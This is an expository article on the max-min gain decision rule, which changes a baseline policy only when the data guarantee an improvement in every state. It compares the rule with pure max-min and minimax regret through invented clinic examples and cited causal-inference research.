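# Max-min gain over a baseline: changing the status quo only when the data clearly support it

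## Choosing when the data do not settle which option is better

A clinic sometimes has to decide whether to keep its established treatment for an illness or replace it. If it knew how many patients would recover under each option, it would pick the one with the most recoveries. But its records usually have gaps, and the data it has fit several different accounts of what each treatment does. Governments setting climate policy face a similar problem. Researchers have proposed several rules for making such decisions. One is max-min gain, in which the decision-maker compares every alternative with a fixed baseline, such as the clinic's current care, and picks the one with the largest worst-case improvement over it. The rule uses terms from decision theory and the statistics of cause and effect.

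### States, policies and welfare

A *state* is one complete description of how the world might be, which determines the outcome of every action. For example, the clinic's current care might cure half its patients in one state and a tenth of them in another. Only one state is the true one, and the clinic does not know which. The *ambiguity set* contains all the states that the data and the stated assumptions leave possible. The economist Charles Manski points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that this approach is limited to "known unknowns", so a possibility that nobody thought of plays no part in the decision.

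A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each person or situation based on what the decision maker observes. Examples are "give everyone the new drug" and "give the new drug to patients over sixty and current care to the rest". The *welfare* of a policy in a given state is the average outcome it would produce there, with higher being better. Before the clinic can use the data, it must decide what counts as a good outcome, which is a value judgement. Manski gives the example of choosing between monitoring a patient at risk of illness and treating the patient aggressively. Aggressive treatment may prevent more illness but cause more side effects, so scoring the outcomes requires weighing one against the other. The clinic here counts only recoveries, so it measures welfare as the number of recoveries per 100 patients.

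Welfare depends partly on outcomes that nobody will ever see. Each patient has one *potential outcome* for every available action, which is what would happen to that patient under that action. The clinic gives a patient either current care or the new drug, so it observes only one of the two outcomes. The *treatment effect* is the average difference an action makes to the outcome, for everyone or for people with given characteristics. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, warns that trying each action on a different day does not reveal both potential outcomes. Someone who skipped aspirin yesterday and kept the headache, then took aspirin today and lost it, still doesn't know what would have happened today without aspirin, because the headache might have gone away anyway.

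The way patients are assigned to treatment can distort comparisons between the treated and the untreated. Ding simulated 500 patients with an average treatment effect close to −0.5, meaning that the treatment did harm on average. When an all-knowing doctor treated only the patients who would not be worse off for it, the treated patients did better than the untreated by 2.17. When the doctor decided by coin flip, the difference was −0.55, close to the true average effect. Random assignment removes this distortion, provided that patients take their assigned treatment and researchers can follow up with all of them.

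### What more data cannot fix

Sampling error is the gap between a sample and the population it came from, and it shrinks as the sample grows. If half of a random sample of 100 patients recover, the usual margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, compared with about 1 point for a sample of 10,000.

Under *partial identification*, even unlimited data of the given kind would narrow a quantity only to a range. The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated this problem from sampling error in 1949 by asking what a researcher could still not work out after learning the exact probability distribution of the observations. Real studies usually have both problems, and analysts often express sampling error with confidence sets. It is easier, though, to begin with a clinic that has so many records that sampling error is negligible.

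Missing outcomes are the simplest case. Manski analysed them in 1989 with an example about homelessness, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) retells. A researcher wants to know the probability that a person who is homeless today will have a home in six months, but six months later interviewers can find only some of the people in the original sample.

The clinic has the same trouble. Of every 100 patients who receive its current care, 60 come back for a check-up and 40 do not. Ten of the 60 have recovered. The overall recovery rate is then

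recovery rate = (10/60) × 0.60 + *m* × 0.40,

where *m* is the recovery rate among the 40 who stayed away. The records contain no information about *m*, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. If *m* is 0, the overall rate is 0.10. If *m* is 1, the rate is 0.50. Current care therefore cures somewhere between 10 and 50 patients in every 100.

Econometricians call these limits *worst-case bounds*. As Molinari explains, they rest on no assumption about the missing outcomes and so give the widest range consistent with the data. Getting a narrower range from the same data requires an assumption, because the records would be the same whether all 40 absent patients recovered or none did. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the outcomes are missing. Better follow-up would narrow it, but adding a million patients with the same rate of absence would not.

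Assuming that the absent patients recovered at the same rate as the others would also narrow it. Then *m* would be 1/6, and current care would cure about 17 patients in 100. Researchers often make this assumption, called "missing at random", but Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Patients who feel well may not bother to return, and those who have become very ill may not be able to.

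Weaker assumptions can narrow a range without reducing it to a point. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians give three separate ranges for the probability of survival: 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If we assume that survival is equally likely in the three groups of patients, the probability must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where all three ranges overlap. Without that assumption, the records do not justify the narrower range.

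This problem also affects estimates of treatment effects, even when every patient returns, because the outcome under the treatment a patient did not receive is always missing. Suppose that doctors at another clinic used their own judgement to give a new drug to 40 of 100 patients and current care to the other 60. Of these, 28 of the 40 (70%) and 30 of the 60 (50%) recovered. If all 100 had received the drug, anywhere from 28 to 88 might have recovered, and if all 100 had received current care, anywhere from 30 to 70. The drug's effect relative to current care therefore lies between 28 − 70 = −42 and 88 − 30 = +58 recoveries per 100 patients.

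Before seeing any data, the clinic could have said only that the effect was between −100 and +100, so the records have halved the range. They do not show whether the drug helps, and more records of this kind never will, because without further assumptions a range obtained this way always includes zero.

William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in the 1950s but gave up on them because, as Ding notes, they were often very conservative. Manski's answer is that researchers should report a wide range when the data and credible assumptions support nothing narrower. That seems right as a standard for reporting, but a clinic that accepts it still has to decide how to treat its patients.

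### Two ways to choose

Suppose the clinic with the 40 absent patients could replace its current care with option A, C or D, but must give everyone the same option. The invented figures below show recoveries per 100 patients in two states consistent with the data.

| Option | State 1: all the absent patients recovered | State 2: none of them did |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current care | 50 | 10 |
| A | 52 | 12 |
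| C | 45 | 40 |
| D | 41 | 41 |

The row for current care comes from the worst-case bounds. The state also matters for the other options, because the absent patients' outcomes are evidence of how severe the illness is. The table can leave out the states in between, in which only some of the absent patients recovered, if each option's welfare changes linearly from one column to the other. In that case, an option's lowest welfare and its largest shortfall from the best option always occur in one of the two columns.

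Option A is better than current care in both states, so a clinic that cares only about recoveries has no reason to keep current care while A is available. The choice among A, C and D is harder because A is best in State 1, D is best in State 2, and C falls between them in both.

If the clinic could assign a believable probability to each state, it would only need to compare averages. Let *p* be the probability of State 1. Expected recoveries are 12 + 40*p* under A, 40 + 5*p* under C and 41 under D. D has the highest average when *p* is below 0.2, C when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and A when it is above 0.8. The best choice therefore depends heavily on *p*, but the clinic's records have no bearing on its value. Decision theorists have developed other criteria for people who find no particular value of *p* credible.

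*Pure max-min*, which most of the literature calls maximin, picks the policy with the highest worst-case welfare. If *W*(*d*, *s*) is the welfare of policy *d* in state *s*, then the worst-case welfare of *d* is the smallest value of *W*(*d*, *s*) across the states in the ambiguity set.

*Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest shortfall from the best available policy in each state is smallest. The shortfall is the policy's regret:

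regret of *d* in state *s* = (highest welfare any available policy achieves in *s*) − *W*(*d*, *s*).

Option A gives the highest welfare in State 1 (52), and option D gives the highest in State 2 (41). An option's regret in each state is the highest welfare in that state minus the option's own welfare.

| Option | Worst-case welfare | Regret in State 1 | Regret in State 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
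| Current care | 10 | 2 | 31 | 31 |
| A | 12 | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| C | 40 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 41 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Pure max-min picks D, which guarantees 41 recoveries. Minimax regret picks C, which is not the best option in either state but is never more than 7 recoveries behind the best.

The two criteria lead to different choices because they treat State 1 differently. If State 1 is true, a clinic that chose D gets 41 recoveries when it could have had 52. That loss does not matter under pure max-min, since D's worst case is 41 either way. Minimax regret includes the full loss, so a clinic using it accepts one fewer recovery in State 2 to reduce that loss. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, prefers minimax regret because a policy with small maximum regret is close to the best available policy in every state.

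The choice of criterion sometimes makes no difference. If the best achievable welfare is the same in every state, regret is that constant minus welfare, so the policy with the highest worst-case welfare also has the smallest maximum regret. The criteria also agree when the data reveal the welfare of every option exactly. Under partial identification they can disagree, and Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, concludes that a decision rule can then be optimal only relative to a chosen criterion.

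According to Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) and *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), Abraham Wald studied pure max-min in his 1950 work on statistical decisions, and Leonard Savage, who called it "ultrapessimistic", proposed minimax regret in 1951. Neither criterion gives current care special standing. However, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye show in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) that pure max-min typically preserves the status quo when a planner uses it to choose, before the data arrive, how to respond to them.

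## The max-min gain rule and why it keeps the baseline

Unlike pure max-min and minimax regret, max-min gain gives the clinic's current care special standing. The decision maker starts by fixing a baseline policy *b*. The gain of any policy *d* in a state *s* is its welfare minus the baseline's welfare in the same state:

gain of *d* in state *s* = *W*(*d*, *s*) − *W*(*b*, *s*).

The worst-case gain of *d* is its smallest gain across the ambiguity set *S*. Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, use the name "max-min gain" for the criterion that picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain:

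choose *d* to maximise min over *s* in *S* of [*W*(*d*, *s*) − *W*(*b*, *s*)].

If the clinic takes current care as its baseline, it can find the gains by subtracting the current-care row from every row of the four-option table.

| Option | Gain in State 1 | Gain in State 2 | Worst-case gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current care | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −5 | 30 | −5 |
| D | −9 | 31 | −9 |

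The max-min gain rule picks A, with a guaranteed gain of 2 recoveries per 100 patients. On the same figures, pure max-min picks D and minimax regret picks C. The max-min gain rule ranks both D and C below current care, because either would cure fewer patients than current care if State 1 were true.

If A were not available, the clinic would keep current care, passing up 30 extra recoveries in State 2 to avoid losing 5 in State 1. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the clinic wants to protect current care.

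### Why the chosen policy is safe

A policy is safe if it is no worse than the baseline in every state of the ambiguity set. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) showed that the rule always returns a safe policy. They studied sequences of decisions, in which each action affects the next situation, but their three-step argument works for any decision.

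1. The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every state, so its worst-case gain is zero.
2. If the baseline is one of the available policies, the largest worst-case gain is at least zero, because the decision maker can always get zero by choosing the baseline.
3. The chosen policy therefore has a gain of at least zero in every state of the ambiguity set. If the true state is in that set, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline.

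The proof doesn't need a probability for any state, and it shows that the true gain is at least as large as the worst-case gain. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, point out that this makes an improvement easy to check. The analyst computes the worst-case gain, and if it is far enough above zero to outweigh sampling error, the new policy is better than the old one.

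*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) explicitly states the two premises, either of which can fail: the baseline must be in the class of policies under consideration, and the truth must be in the set of possibilities.

Suppose the manufacturers stop making both the drug used in current care and the one used in option A. The clinic must now choose between C and D, whose worst-case gains are −5 and −9. Max-min gain picks C, which could cure 5 fewer patients per 100 than current care did. This choice is not safe because step 2 no longer holds. The same problem can occur less visibly when an analyst searches only among simple policies, such as age limits, and the existing policy is not that simple. Kallus and Zhou's remedy is to make sure the class of policies being searched includes the baseline.

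Now suppose that both drugs are available, but A reacts badly with a common medicine and nobody at the clinic has considered this. A actually cures 45 patients per 100, while current care cures 50. The clinic would still pick A, expecting at least 2 more recoveries per 100 patients, and would get 5 fewer. The calculation misses this loss because it finds the worst case only among the states in the ambiguity set. This failure seems more serious than the other one, because the clinic can easily check whether current care is among its options but has no comparable way to check whether its ambiguity set includes the truth.

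The definition also does not settle ties. An option that matches current care in one state and beats it in the other has a worst-case gain of zero, the same as current care. If the clinic breaks ties in favour of the baseline, it changes its policy only for an alternative that is strictly better in every state.

### Comparing both policies in the same state

A more obvious way to protect current care is to work out a range of outcomes for each option separately. The clinic would switch only if the new option's worst case were at least as good as current care's best case. Petrik and colleagues describe this as the standard test for whether a new policy is an improvement.

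Option A is better than current care in both states, but it fails the test because its worst case is 12 recoveries and current care's best case is 50. Current care even fails the test against itself, since its worst case is 10 recoveries and its best is 50. Petrik and colleagues note that a baseline can fail this way whenever the uncertainty is large.

The test compares A's result in State 2 with current care's result in State 1, but only one of those states can be true. The whole spread in both rows comes from what happened to the 40 absent patients. Both options do well if those patients recovered and badly if they did not. Subtracting current care's result from A's within each state removes this shared uncertainty.

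The separate-ranges test is still safe, because a policy that passes it is at least as good as the baseline in every state. But it is stricter than necessary unless the new option's worst case and the baseline's best case can occur together. They could at the other clinic, where the new drug might have cured 28 to 88 patients per 100 and current care 30 to 70. Outcomes under the drug are missing for the 60 patients who did not take it, and outcomes under current care are missing for the 40 who did. Nothing in the records connects these two sets of missing outcomes, so it is possible that the drug would have cured only 28 and current care 70. The correct worst-case gain from giving everyone the drug is therefore 28 − 70 = −42, the lower limit of the drug's effect.

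Even at that clinic, the separate-ranges test is too strict for a policy that changes only part of the baseline. Suppose the clinic considers giving the drug only to patients over sixty. Everyone else stays on current care, so their outcomes are the same under both policies and cancel out of the gain. But the test assumes the worst outcomes for them under the new policy and the best under the old one. Petrik and colleagues designed their method partly to allow such changes, which improve on the baseline where the evidence is good and keep it elsewhere.

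### When the data give a range for the treatment effect

Many studies report a range for a treatment effect instead of a table of states. Suppose the effect of treating a patient group, compared with not treating it, lies between *L* and *U*. The rule's choice then depends on the baseline.

If the baseline is no treatment, the gain from treating is the treatment effect, which is at worst *L*. The gain from not treating is zero, so the clinic should treat only when *L* is above zero.

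If the baseline is to treat, the gain from stopping is minus the treatment effect. At worst, this gain is −*U*, when the treatment helps as much as the data allow. The gain from continuing is zero, so the clinic should stop only when *U* is below zero.

If the range includes zero, the clinic keeps doing what it did before, because any departure from that default might do harm. The best possible worst-case gain is then zero, which the clinic gets by keeping the default. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2018), in *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding*, prove this for any default policy, including one that treats only some patients. They measure outcomes as losses, so their signs are reversed.

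Consider a clinic with three equally large groups of patients. The invented effects below are in recoveries per 100 patients in each group.

| Patients | Effect of treatment | Decision if the baseline is to treat no one | Decision if the baseline is to treat everyone |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Under 40 | −5 to 25 | Do not treat | Treat |
| 40 to 60 | 2 to 20 | Treat, gaining at least 2 | Treat |
| Over 60 | −20 to −3 | Do not treat | Stop, gaining at least 3 |

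For patients over 40, the evidence is clear enough that both baselines lead to the same decisions. For patients under 40, the decision depends entirely on the clinic's baseline. A clinic that was not treating them will not begin, because treatment could reduce recoveries by 5 per 100, even though the possible benefit is five times as large. A clinic that was already treating them will continue, because stopping could reduce recoveries by 25 per 100.

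Lei and colleagues find the same asymmetry in randomised trials whose participants may not represent the wider population. The threshold for treating is higher when the baseline is not to treat.

Cui applied the interval rule to data on 3,010 young men in the United States to determine which of them should continue their education after high school in order to earn more than the median wage. The baseline came from an ordinary statistical analysis, which assumed that the data recorded every relevant difference between those who had continued and those who had not. Under this baseline, 2,106 of the men should continue their education and the other 904 should not.

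Cui then calculated ranges for the effect without that assumption. The calculation used whether each man lived near a four-year college, which affects whether people attend but is assumed not to affect their wages in any other way. Under the interval rule, the recommendation changed to further education for 45 of the 904 men and away from it for 8 of the 2,106. The other 2,957 men, about 98% of the total, kept their original recommendation.

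That figure could easily give readers too much confidence in the original analysis. The range lay entirely above zero for 323 men, including the 45 whose recommendation switched to further education. Further education was therefore clearly beneficial for only 278 of the 2,106 men whom the baseline had already advised to continue. Another 8 of those men were switched away from it. For the remaining 1,820, the ranges did not show whether further education would help, and they kept their recommendation only because it was the baseline.

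### When each group can be decided separately

The clinic in the table made a separate decision for each age group. This works only if each group's effect can take any value within its own range, whatever the effects in the other groups. D'Adamo (2023), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, calls a set of possible effects with this property "rectangular". All the groups could then be at their worst at the same time, so a policy's overall worst-case gain is the average of the groups' worst-case gains, weighted by group size. The clinic therefore maximizes the overall worst-case gain by choosing the option with the largest worst-case gain in each group.

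According to D'Adamo, bounds typically have this property if they use no assumptions about how outcomes vary with people's characteristics. For instance, assuming that a drug's benefit never falls with age would link the age groups, because a large benefit for the young would imply a large benefit for the old.

When data link the effects in different groups, max-min gain can treat patients it would leave untreated if it considered each group separately. Suppose a clinic treats no one at present and has two equally large groups, each with a treatment effect between −5 and 25 extra recoveries per 100 patients. Considered separately, neither group qualifies for treatment. But suppose a trial has also shown that the average effect across the two groups is at least 5. If the effect in one group is −5, the effect in the other must then be at least 15. Treating both groups guarantees a gain of at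 least 5 recoveries per 100 patients, so max-min gain treats both.

The example also shows a limit of the safety guarantee. Treating both groups cannot lower average welfare across all patients, but it might still harm one group. A clinic that wants to protect each group would have to require a non-negative worst-case gain in each.

A restricted policy class can create the same kind of trade-off even when the bounds are not linked. D'Adamo notes that budgets, fairness requirements or the need for a policy that people can understand may rule out many policies. Suppose that the clinic with three age groups treats no one at present and can only set a maximum age for treatment. It would like to treat patients aged 40 to 60, who would gain at least 2, but any age limit that includes them also includes the patients under 40, who might lose 5. Treating everyone up to 60 has a worst-case gain of

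(−5 + 2 + 0) / 3 = −1

recovery per 100 patients. The clinic therefore treats no one and gives up a benefit that it could have guaranteed to the middle group.

If the range for patients aged 40 to 60 started at 8 instead of 2, the worst-case gain would be +1, and the clinic would treat both groups. Patients under 40 would receive a treatment that might harm them, because the guaranteed benefit to older patients would outweigh the possible loss. The sizes of the limits and of the groups matter here because the policies are restricted; without a restriction, only the sign of *L* or *U* matters for each group.

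The calculation is fairly simple as long as the bounds are rectangular. D'Adamo shows that the analyst can replace the unknown effect with *L* wherever the baseline does not treat and with *U* wherever it does. The max-min gain policy is then the policy in the class that would be best if those numbers were the true effects.

### Choosing among several improvements

When several alternatives beat the baseline in every state, max-min gain also ranks them. Suppose the original clinic had another option, E, which cures 58 patients per 100 in State 1 and 11 in State 2. E's gains over current care are 8 and 1, while A's are 2 and 2. Both options are safe, but the rule picks A because its smallest gain is 2 and E's is 1. By choosing A over E, the clinic gives up 6 recoveries per 100 patients in State 1 to get one more in State 2. Petrik and colleagues show that choosing at random between policies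 can sometimes guarantee more than any single policy.

The ranking is simpler when the data give a separate range for each action and the actions' values can vary independently within those ranges. An action's worst-case gain is then its lower limit minus the baseline's upper limit. Suppose current care, the baseline, cures 30 to 45 patients per 100, drug X cures 50 to 70, and drug Y cures 55 to 60. The worst-case gain is 50 − 45 = 5 for X and 55 − 45 = 10 for Y, so the rule picks Y. Because the same baseline upper limit is subtracted for every alternative, the one with the highest lower limit always ranks first among them.

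Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, treat one action as better than all the alternatives when its lower limit exceeds all their upper limits. Neither drug meets that standard, because X might cure more patients than Y or fewer. Max-min gain can still choose between them because it only requires a drug to beat current care. The clinic can be sure that Y is better than current care, but not that it is better than X.

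### Other names for the same rule

The idea predates the name "max-min gain". Lei and colleagues credit Kallus and Zhou with the point that this approach provides "safe" improvements, which keep the status quo "unless the data lets us unequivocally prefer another action". Kallus and Zhou described their aim as the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. They took the term "policy improvement" from earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, and they cite Petrik and colleagues as part of that work.

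Cui lists a criterion called "healthcare decision-making", under which a doctor departs from the standard of care only if *L* is above zero. This is max-min gain with the standard of care as the baseline. Cui suggests that most applied researchers already behave this way, relying on standard care and waiting for more conclusive studies when a range includes zero. D'Adamo calls the rule "maximin impact" when the baseline is to treat no one.

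The most confusing name is "minimax regret relative to a baseline", variants of which D'Adamo, Cui and several others use. Here regret means the baseline's welfare minus the new policy's welfare in the same state, which is the gain with its sign reversed. Minimizing the largest regret is therefore the same as maximizing the smallest gain. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) defines regret the same way, so a negative regret means an improvement.

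The name is easily confused with Savage's minimax regret. Kallus, Mao and Zhou call their solution "the minimax regret policy", although they measure regret against a default rather than the best available policy. For the clinic's four options, measuring regret against current care leads to A, while Savage's version leads to C.

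## How it differs from maximising the worst-case outcome

Pure max-min and max-min gain both rank policies by their worst case, but max-min gain first subtracts the baseline's welfare in each state. Sometimes this subtraction changes nothing.

### When the baseline's welfare is known

Suppose the baseline's welfare is the same number, *c*, in every state of the ambiguity set. Then for any policy *d*,

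min over *s* of [*W*(*d*, *s*) − *W*(*b*, *s*)] = min over *s* of [*W*(*d*, *s*) − *c*] = [min over *s* of *W*(*d*, *s*)] − *c*.

If the baseline's welfare is the same number *c* in every scenario, each policy's worst-case gain is its worst-case welfare minus *c*. Subtracting *c* from every score doesn't change the ranking, so maximising worst-case gain and maximising worst-case welfare choose the same policy.

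Suppose a clinic has given all its patients current care, followed up every one, and expects its future patients to be similar. If 30 in 100 recovered, current care has a worst-case welfare of 30 and a worst-case gain of 0. A new drug that would cure between 35 and 60 in 100 has a worst-case welfare of 35 and a worst-case gain of 5, so both criteria favour the drug.

Ben-Michael and colleagues rely on this equivalence in studying a scoring rule that advises American judges about releasing people before trial. The data come from cases that the existing rule scored, so they show how well that rule performed, and only the results of other rules are uncertain. They define their method as pure max-min but note that minimizing the largest loss relative to the existing rule gives the same policy. For treatments, D'Adamo states that the two criteria coincide if the data show the average untreated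 outcome for people with any given characteristics, as they typically do when nobody has received the treatment yet.

The relevant quantity is the baseline's welfare among the people the new policy will affect. A clinic may know exactly how current care performed last year but not how it will perform next year, because the patients might be sicker.

### Uncertainty that affects every option

If State 1 also brought a flu outbreak that prevented 10 recoveries per 100 patients under each of the clinic's four options, pure max-min would switch from D to C. If the outbreak prevented 40 recoveries per 100, it would pick A.

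| Recoveries prevented in State 1 | Worst case, current care | Worst case, A | Worst case, C | Worst case, D | Pure max-min picks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 40 | 41 | D |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 35 | 31 | C |
| 40 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 1 | A |

Max-min gain picks A in all three rows. If an event lowers every option's welfare by *k* in some state, the gain of *d* in that state becomes

[*W*(*d*, *s*) − *k*] − [*W*(*b*, *s*) − *k*] = *W*(*d*, *s*) − *W*(*b*, *s*),

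which is what it was before. Regret doesn't change either, because the best option's welfare also falls by *k*, so minimax regret still picks C.

Some decision theorists think a good criterion should have this property. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) uses axioms to study criteria for decisions under uncertainty. One axiom, column linearity, requires that adding the same amount to every option's outcome in one state never changes the ranking. On this view, the flu cannot be a reason to prefer C to D, because it does equal damage under both.

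The property is also useful in practice. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, discuss a planner who must decide how much electricity-generating capacity Britain should build without knowing how many homes will switch to hydrogen heating. The cost of hydrogen infrastructure depends on the scenario but not on the planner's decision. Under pure max-min, this cost can still determine which scenario is the worst, and therefore how much capacity to build. The planner would then have to estimate a cost that the decision doesn't affect, which is often hard to do. Anderson and Zachary therefore favour rules that compare options within each scenario. They are discussing minimax regret, but the hydrogen cost also cancels when the planner measures each option against a fixed baseline.

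### Is pure max-min too pessimistic?

Critics often complain that pure max-min considers only states in which everything goes badly. Anderson and Zachary imagine a disaster scenario in which every decision costs more than it would in any other scenario. Pure max-min picks the decision that is least bad in the disaster, even if the decisions barely differ there and differ greatly in other scenarios. They also show that pure max-min corresponds to extreme risk aversion, in which the worst scenario dominates the choice at any probability above zero.

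One comparison of average performance used random problems with three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, with each cost drawn independently between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under pure max-min and 0.329 under minimax regret. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely could have reduced it to 0.325. The difference is modest, and the comparison did not include max-min gain.

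Lei and colleagues repeat the complaint but accept that some decision makers do want protection in the worst states. Suppose the clinic would have to close if fewer than 30 patients in 100 recovered. Option D guarantees 41 recoveries and option A only 12, so the clinic has a good reason to choose D. If it used max-min gain, it would still choose A, and it would have to close in State 2.

A clinic with this concern could instead change its measure of welfare, so that each recovery counts for more when few patients recover. The flu outbreak would then lower welfare more under some options than others, and max-min gain would reflect the difference. The property in Milnor's postulate is therefore only as reasonable as the clinic's welfare scale.

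The complaint also applies in part to max-min gain. Suppose the clinic adds a third state, in which the illness has become resistant to treatment and every option cures 3 patients per 100. Pure max-min now gives all four options the same score. Under max-min gain, A's worst-case gain falls from 2 to 0, so A ties with current care, although A is still better in the other two states. If current care cured 4 patients per 100 in the third state and the other options cured 3, both criteria would keep current care because of that one extra recovery. Minimax regret would pick C in either case.

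Subtracting the baseline therefore removes the effect of how bad a state is for everyone, but a single state can still rule out a change, so it matters greatly which states are listed. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner chooses one quantity, such as generating capacity, two scenarios are usually enough to determine the minimax choice. The proof requires costs to have a regular shape, with no separate low points. It also applies to losses relative to a baseline, because subtracting a fixed number in each scenario does not change that shape.

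### Why max-min gain stays closer to the baseline

If an alternative has a positive worst-case gain, its worst-case welfare is also higher than the baseline's. Let *g* be the worst-case gain of policy *d*, and let *t* be the state in which *d* does worst. Then

*W*(*d*, *t*) ≥ *W*(*b*, *t*) + *g* ≥ (worst-case welfare of *b*) + *g*.

The first step holds because *d* beats the baseline by at least *g* in every state, and the second because the baseline's welfare in state *t* cannot be below its worst case. For example, Option A's worst case is 12 recoveries, current care's is 10, and *g* is 2.

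The converse is false. Option C has a worst case of 40 recoveries, compared with 10 for current care, but its worst-case gain is −5. A clinic choosing only between C and current care would switch to C under pure max-min but keep current care under max-min gain.

In a choice between the baseline and one alternative, both criteria switch when the alternative guarantees an improvement, but pure max-min sometimes switches without that guarantee. With more alternatives, the two criteria may switch to different policies, as they do with A and D. But if any alternative guarantees an improvement, pure max-min will not keep the baseline either, because that alternative has a better worst case.

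The two rules are easy to compare when the data give a separate range of possible outcomes for each option. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives both for records in which unrecorded factors may have influenced who received treatment. Pure max-min assigns treatment if the lowest possible treated outcome is above the lowest possible untreated outcome. Max-min gain, with no treatment as the baseline, assigns it only if that outcome is above the *highest* possible untreated outcome.

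Suppose a drug cures between 35 and 88 patients per 100 and current care cures between 30 and 70. Pure max-min picks the drug because its worst case, 35, is higher than current care's, 30. But if the two results can vary independently, the drug could cure anywhere from 35 fewer to 58 more patients per 100 than current care. Jin and colleagues object that comparing the two lower limits gives no information about the size of the effect. D'Adamo describes pure max-min as pessimistic about outcomes both with and without treatment, and max-min gain over no treatment as pessimistic about what the treatment adds.

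### When trial participants are unrepresentative

Lei and colleagues compare the criteria in randomized trials whose participants may differ from the people who will eventually get the treatment. Trials of antidepressants, for example, rely on volunteers, and the results may not apply to people who would not volunteer.

If the trial had too many young people, an analyst can look at each age group separately. It is harder to account for ways in which participants differ from other people of the same age that nobody recorded. Lei and colleagues limit this hidden bias with a number, Γ (gamma), which is at least 1. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, each person's probability of being in the trial, given their potential outcomes, must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the group's average. If Γ is 1, the participants in each group are effectively a random sample of that group. If Γ is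 2, some people may be twice as likely to take part as the average for their group, and others half as likely.

The ambiguity set contains every wider population that could have produced the trial under this limit. To find the lowest possible average outcome, the analyst gives the worst results in the trial as much weight as Γ allows and the best results as little. With Γ = 2, the lowest third of results counts double and the rest count half. In general, the share that receives extra weight is 1/(Γ + 1).

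The invented health scores below are for one group of patients with the same recorded characteristics, where Γ is 2.

| | Average of lowest third | Average of middle third | Average of highest third | Trial average | Possible average in the wider population |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Treated | 20 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 40 to 75 |
| Untreated | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 45 to 55 |

The treatment effect in the trial is 10 points. In the wider population, it could be anywhere from −15 points (40 − 55) to +30 points (75 − 45).

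Lei and colleagues turn these ranges into thresholds for the trial effect. Their formulas use *conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance that averages the outcomes in one tail of a distribution. Here it is the average of the outcomes left after discarding the lowest 1/(Γ + 1). This upper average is 80 for the treated patients and 55 for the untreated. The lower average, calculated after discarding the same share from the top, is 45 for both. Under each criterion, the group is treated if the trial effect is at least (1 − 1/Γ) times a difference between two of these averages.

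| Criterion | Difference used | Threshold in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Max-min gain, baseline treats everyone | Treated lower average − untreated upper average | ½ × (45 − 55) = −5 |
| Pure max-min | Treated upper average − untreated upper average | ½ × (80 − 55) = 12.5 |
| Max-min gain, baseline treats no one | Treated upper average − untreated lower average | ½ × (80 − 45) = 17.5 |

The trial effect of 10 lies between the two max-min gain thresholds, so under that criterion the clinic would keep whichever baseline it has. Under pure max-min, it would leave these patients untreated whatever the baseline. Under minimax regret, it would treat them, because the threshold is 6.25, halfway between the two max-min gain thresholds.

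Lei and colleagues prove that the three thresholds in the table always come in this order, although some may be equal. The order holds because an upper average can never be below the corresponding lower average. The highest threshold uses the untreated lower average where the pure max-min threshold uses the untreated upper average, so the gap between them depends on how much untreated outcomes vary. If all untreated patients in the group had the same outcome, the gap would be zero, as it is when the baseline is known.

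Max-min gain keeps any baseline whose threshold lies between its own two thresholds, so a clinic that already used the pure max-min policy would keep it. The pure max-min threshold can be negative, so that policy can treat more people than the ordinary rule of treating whenever the trial effect is at least zero. Max-min gain over no treatment never treats more people than the ordinary rule, because the wider population might be just like the trial and a guaranteed benefit therefore has to appear in the trial too.

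### A simulation with a hidden trait

Lei and colleagues tested the criteria on simulated people with one recorded characteristic, *x*, spread evenly between −3 and 3. Treatment raised everyone's outcome by 1.5 points, but people with a hidden trait lost 5*x* points if *x* was positive. The trait was present in 20% of the study population. The researchers varied this percentage in the target population, to which the policy would apply, and tried values of Γ from 1 to 4.

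The table gives average outcomes in the target population over six simulated datasets. Treating nobody would give an average of about zero.

| Policy | Trait share 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary rule (Γ = 1) | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Pure max-min (Γ = 4) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Max-min gain, baseline treats no one (Γ = 4) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
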